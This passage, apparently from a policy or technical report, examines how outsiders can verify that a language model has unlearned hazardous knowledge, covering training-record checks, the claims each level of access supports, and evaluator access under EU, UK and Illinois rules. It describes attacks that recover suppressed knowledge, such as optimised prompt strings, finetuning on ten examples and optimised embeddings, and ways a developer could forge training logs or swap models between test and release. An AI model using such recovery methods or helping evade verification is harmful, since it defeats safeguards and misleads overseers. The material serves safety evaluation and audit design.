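*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls the necessary record a training transcript, which contains the data, the training settings and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Repeating the training run to check the transcript would take as much computation as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes three checks that need less computation. They require the training code as well as the transcript.

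First, the verifier can test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data that the developer says it was just trained on, because a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. With a 1% sample, this adds about 1.3% to the compute needed for training. Second, the verifier can repeat a few suspicious stretches of training and compare the resulting weights with the developer's next checkpoint.

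Third, the developer must calculate the random seed from a digital fingerprint of the entire dataset. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one document changes both unpredictably. This makes it much harder to forge a log as Thudi and colleagues described, because the developer can no longer choose substitute batches that produce the right changes. Checking the starting weights is especially important for distillation, because a developer could claim to have used a fresh network but secretly start from the old model. The outputs could be the same, as they were for Lee and colleagues' bilingual model.

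These checks are much better at confirming the data a developer declares than at finding data it conceals. A verifier can't test whether a model has just trained on a document without knowing that the document exists. In an experiment with a small version of GPT-2, Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% more data, roughly 25 million tokens, to one stretch of training. Repeating that stretch exposed the addition, but they say a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape detection. A transcript could therefore help show that a developer left out a large body of virology papers, but not that it left out the one web page with a woman's phone number.

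The declared data needs checking too, because even an honest developer's filter may have missed something. The verifier should test the filter on a fresh sample of documents that experts have labelled. For SGTM or GRAM, the verifier also needs the labels, the code that controls which weights each text can change, and proof that the released model lacks the deleted parts. For distillation, the verifier needs the unlearned model and the text used to train the new network to imitate it.

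Developers are unlikely to give all this to an outsider because it includes some of their most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a secure computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer would disclose only digital fingerprints of the data and weights beforehand. The verifier would still need hardware that can reproduce parts of the original training. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, because the developer can't fingerprint data that is generated during training beforehand.

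## What may a safety claim say at each level of access?

The simplest public claim a developer can make after having a model unlearn a subject is "the model does not know X", where X might be a branch of virology or a woman's phone number. No existing test can establish this for a large language model, because the claim covers every way of getting X out of the weights, including ways nobody has thought of yet. A claim about what the testers did is easier to defend, such as "these methods, at this budget, recovered no more about X than they did from a model never trained on it".

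A claim that an unlearned model has "no more" knowledge than a never-trained one should also include a number. Suppose the two models receive the same finetuning, then score 28% and 27% on 1,000 four-choice questions. The difference has a margin of error of about four points from chance alone, and more if results vary between finetuning runs. The unlearned model's real advantage could therefore be as large as five points, so the developer should say "at most five points more".

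Wording can have legal consequences too. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, defined roughly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer who ran only a multiple-choice test and then announced that a model "does not know" how to make a pathogen more infectious might have to rely on that exemption. The Act excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, so it may not cover claims about textbook virology.

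### Claims for each level

The numbers in the last column are examples.

| Access | What it identifies | What it only bounds | Assumption needed | What a developer could truthfully publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the model disclosed X during the test | How often it discloses X in use | The test questions are like the ones people will ask | "The model never disclosed X in 3,000 independent questions sampled from real use. We are 95% confident that it does so less than once in 1,000 such questions." |
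| Output probabilities | How probable the model makes the right answer to each test question | How much knowledge of X still affects its answers | The comparison facts are as easy to guess as X | "With new phrasings, we found no sign that the model makes the removed facts more probable than similar facts it never learned." |
| Finetuning through an interface | That the model kept some of X, if it recovers clearly more than a never-trained model | The effort needed to recover X by finetuning | The never-trained model is otherwise comparable, and the service trains on exactly the data it receives | "Finetuning on up to 1,000 examples recovered at most five points more than from a model never trained on X." |
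| Full weights | That the weights hold X, if a small, general change restores many specific answers | The effort needed to recover X by any known method | Attackers have no much better method than the testers | "Finetuning, rounding and changes to activations, with up to 100 hours of computing each, recovered at most five points more than from a model never trained on X." |
| Training records and full weights | That the declared training produced these weights, within the checker's tolerance | How much material about X got into the training data | The records are complete, and the model can't work X out from other material | "We trained this model from scratch after removing an estimated 98% of documents about X. It may have learned something from the rest." |

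Only training records can give a positive reason to think X was never in the model. Tests at the other levels of access can at most put an upper bound on how much of X remains undetected.

A reader can't judge any of these claims without knowing what the testers could do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* made this point in 2024 and warned that a weak audit can do harm by creating false confidence. It also noted that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. A published claim should therefore say who chose the questions and whether the developer saw them before the test.

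More access also brings new ways to get a false result. *SoK* describes an attack that feeds a model optimised numbers in place of ordinary words. The attack can make a model produce text it never learned, so this test also needs a control model that was never trained on the knowledge being tested.

### Is suppression enough?

*SoK* examines whether developers can truly remove knowledge from a language model and whether they need to. It gives a pessimistic answer to the first question. No theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes the influence of the forget set, and no experiment has settled whether it does. It is also unclear whether finding the weights that hold the knowledge would help. In experiments the review cites, changing randomly chosen parts of a model worked just as well as changing the parts that seemed to hold the knowledge.

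The review suggests that gradient ascent turns the forgotten material into a signal to give bad answers. This fits the training objective, which only rewards more errors on prompts containing that material. In one experiment it describes, researchers compared a model's activations for three groups of questions about TOFU's invented authors: ones it had unlearned, ones it was meant to keep and ones it had never seen. After unlearning, activations for the kept and unseen questions were still similar, but those for the unlearned questions were far from both. If the model had simply lost the facts, the unlearned questions should have looked more like the unseen ones. This is good evidence that the model still recognises the unlearned questions, though it could do so without having the answers.

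*SoK* says that suppression, rather than true removal, is enough for many commercial products, as long as the model doesn't reproduce the knowledge under expected conditions of use. It says data protection law may demand removal, but keeping harmful knowledge from users may only require controlling the output. Shankar and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in their survey, which asks for true forgetting of hazardous knowledge and accepts less for personal data. The main difference is that *SoK* assumes people use the product as expected, while Shankar and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights.

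The case for suppression is strong if a company keeps the model on its own servers. Users can only send prompts and read answers, and the company can filter both, limit how many questions each person asks, close suspicious accounts and change the model when someone finds a leak. If nobody can get the knowledge out, its presence in the weights does no harm. Trying to erase it could also damage useful knowledge, as when RMU damaged Zephyr's knowledge of ordinary virology.

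Suppression still has to withstand people trying to defeat it. *SoK* reports an experiment in which optimised strings added to prompts recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a sensible standard for such tests. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, evaluators should be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and developers should test their safeguards against finetuning attacks and attempts to get around refusals.

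Erasure matters because people may gain more access to a model than its interface gives them. A company may release the weights, or someone may steal them. Customers may also be able to finetune the model through the company's service, as OpenAI has allowed with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Łucki and colleagues restored most of the RMU model's score by finetuning it on only ten examples. The possible sources of serious risk listed in the EU code include how a developer releases a model, how easily its safeguards can be removed and the danger of theft.

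Attackers may also invent methods that no tester has tried. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* points out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from work on open models. Researchers used the open models' weights to find harmful prompts that also worked on the closed ones. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't fully protect a model from people who have studied similar weights. But a company can respond to a new attack on a model it hosts, and it can't recall copies of the weights once it has published them.

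### One model with two verdicts

Suppose a company makes a model unlearn a dangerous part of virology and gets the following results, which are invented.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 3,000 independent questions sampled from real use | No disclosures |
| A search by expert testers using prompts alone, which had succeeded on 90% of models known to hide knowledge | No disclosures |
| 1,000 held-out four-choice questions after finetuning on ten related examples | 58% correct |
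| The same questions and finetuning with a never-trained model | 28% correct |

The company first considers offering the model only through its own website, with no finetuning. It needs to estimate how often users will obtain the dangerous material there. The first result puts the rate below about one in 1,000 for ordinary questions, and the second makes it less likely that a skilled attacker would succeed. Finetuning would restore much of the knowledge, but users can't do it. The model passes if the company decided beforehand to accept a rate of one in 1,000.

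That verdict depends on keeping the weights secure. If they have a 2% chance of being stolen each year, there is up to a 2% yearly chance that a thief gets knowledge that finetuning on ten examples could restore. Improving the model's answers to prompts wouldn't reduce this risk. The company could reduce it by protecting the weights better or by erasing the knowledge, and erasure is worth more when theft is more likely. The company could honestly tell the public, "Our tests found no disclosures through the website, but finetuning shows that the weights still hold some of this knowledge."

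The company then considers publishing the weights. It now has to estimate how much effort it would take to recover the knowledge from them, compared with teaching it to a model that never had it. After the same finetuning, the unlearned model scores 30 points higher than the never-trained one, far outside the margin of error, so its weights must have held some of the knowledge. The model fails this test, and its perfect record on prompts doesn't change the result, because people who download the weights can do much more than prompt the model, including finetuning it.

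If the company kept the model on its servers but let customers finetune it, the first verdict would no longer apply. A filter that blocks hazardous training data might not be enough, since Łucki and colleagues' ten examples came from a retain set rather than the hazardous material. The company would have to repeat the relearning test through the new service, with the filter switched on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes finetuning access as especially valuable when users will be able to modify a model. A published claim should name the product it covers, because a model that passes in one product can fail in another.

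### What outsiders can obtain in 2026

When *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* appeared in 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had relied on black-box access, sometimes with limited background documents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argued that black-box tests give concrete evidence of how a system will behave, with fewer risks than deeper access, but it left open when auditors need more. Black-box access can reasonably support a claim about what a hosted model discloses, but not a claim about what someone could recover from its weights.

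By January 2026 access had improved a little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that some evaluators could read a model's written reasoning and had more time than before. But they often had only days, and couldn't check much of what developers told them. The research organisation Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

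The paper proposes three standard levels of access for outside evaluators. The lowest, AL1, is black-box access with minimal information, which rules out a relearning test. At AL2, evaluators can finetune a model on their own data and get a rough estimate of how much hazardous material got past the training filters. They would need that estimate to check a claim that a model never learned a subject. AL3 adds white-box access and controlled searches of the training data.

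Outside testing in Britain depends on voluntary cooperation, as the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains. In September 2026, the institute didn't get to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

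Governments can also interfere with these arrangements. Later that month, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had reversed course by 12 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). The institute will keep its early access, according to Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*), though early access isn't necessarily deep.

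The EU code, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, asks developers for much more. Its drafters expected its rules on serious risks to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Under the code, evaluators should get activations, gradients (calculations of how changing each weight would affect the output) and the model's raw scores for possible next words, "as appropriate". They should also get relevant training data and enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can request access to models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

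Under the code, evaluators can also get the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. If unlearning counts as a safeguard, this could be the model before unlearning, which Zhou and colleagues' check and many tests on activations require. However, because the code includes the words "as appropriate", a developer could argue that an evaluator needs less access.

Under the code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if it searches early for qualified evaluators and can't find any, or if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one that qualifies as a reference. For the second exemption, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of dangerous abilities, apart from minor differences. Suppression can lower those scores without removing the knowledge. The code limits this risk by also requiring that the new model's general abilities be no greater, and that the developer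 know of no difference likely to make it materially riskier.

Illinois will make large developers pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, a requirement that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique among American states. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework, and doesn't have to test a model. If the framework promises relearning tests, for example, the auditor could ask for proof that the developer ran them. But if it promises only multiple-choice tests, the developer could pass the audit without anyone finetuning its model.

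Auditors in Illinois have a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but developers may make them read documents on company premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Developers must publish the auditor's report but may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report (DLA Piper, 2026). The public might therefore learn that a developer followed its procedures without learning which recovery methods it tried.

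### Deeper access without handing over the weights

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and activations and gradients make the model easier to reconstruct. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry useful knowledge from one to another. Supervising them takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

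Other reasons have more to do with the company's own interests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* suggests that developers may fear damage to their reputation or legal liability if an audit finds weaknesses. It also questions whether auditors pose an unusual risk to trade secrets, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. It notes that Google, lobbying the EU in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways, such as input-output tests, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. That may be true of performance, but the unlearning evidence shows that it isn't true of the knowledge held in a model's weights.

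The same paper describes several ways to give auditors white-box tools without letting the weights leave the company. An auditor could send programs to the company's servers and receive the results, perhaps after developing them on a mock model. This needs careful design because sharing a few weights is fairly harmless but sharing the products of weights and activations, for instance, could let someone reconstruct the model. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much like the more than 300 international inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would add legal protection.

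Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also look for secure ways to examine a model's internals. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommend shared definitions of access levels and say that security concerns shouldn't stop safety-critical evaluations. Some of the technology isn't ready. Secure enclaves (protected computing environments) still require everyone involved to be online at once, and such tools must become more efficient before they can handle very large models.

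Relearning tests suit this arrangement because only the scores have to leave the company's servers. An evaluator could send the finetuning examples and test questions, and have the software run the same test on the unlearned model and on one never trained on the knowledge in question. Remote programs could also round the weights or remove a direction from the activations. Running the tests on the company's servers is also safer, because a successful relearning test produces a model with its dangerous knowledge restored, and the company can delete that copy immediately.

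The evaluator still needs proof that the server tested the model the company plans to release. A dishonest company could run the tests on a model trained on filtered data and then release one that had gone through unlearning instead. Hardware that both sides trust could expose the switch by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights, like those Choi and colleagues proposed for training checks, during the test and again at release.
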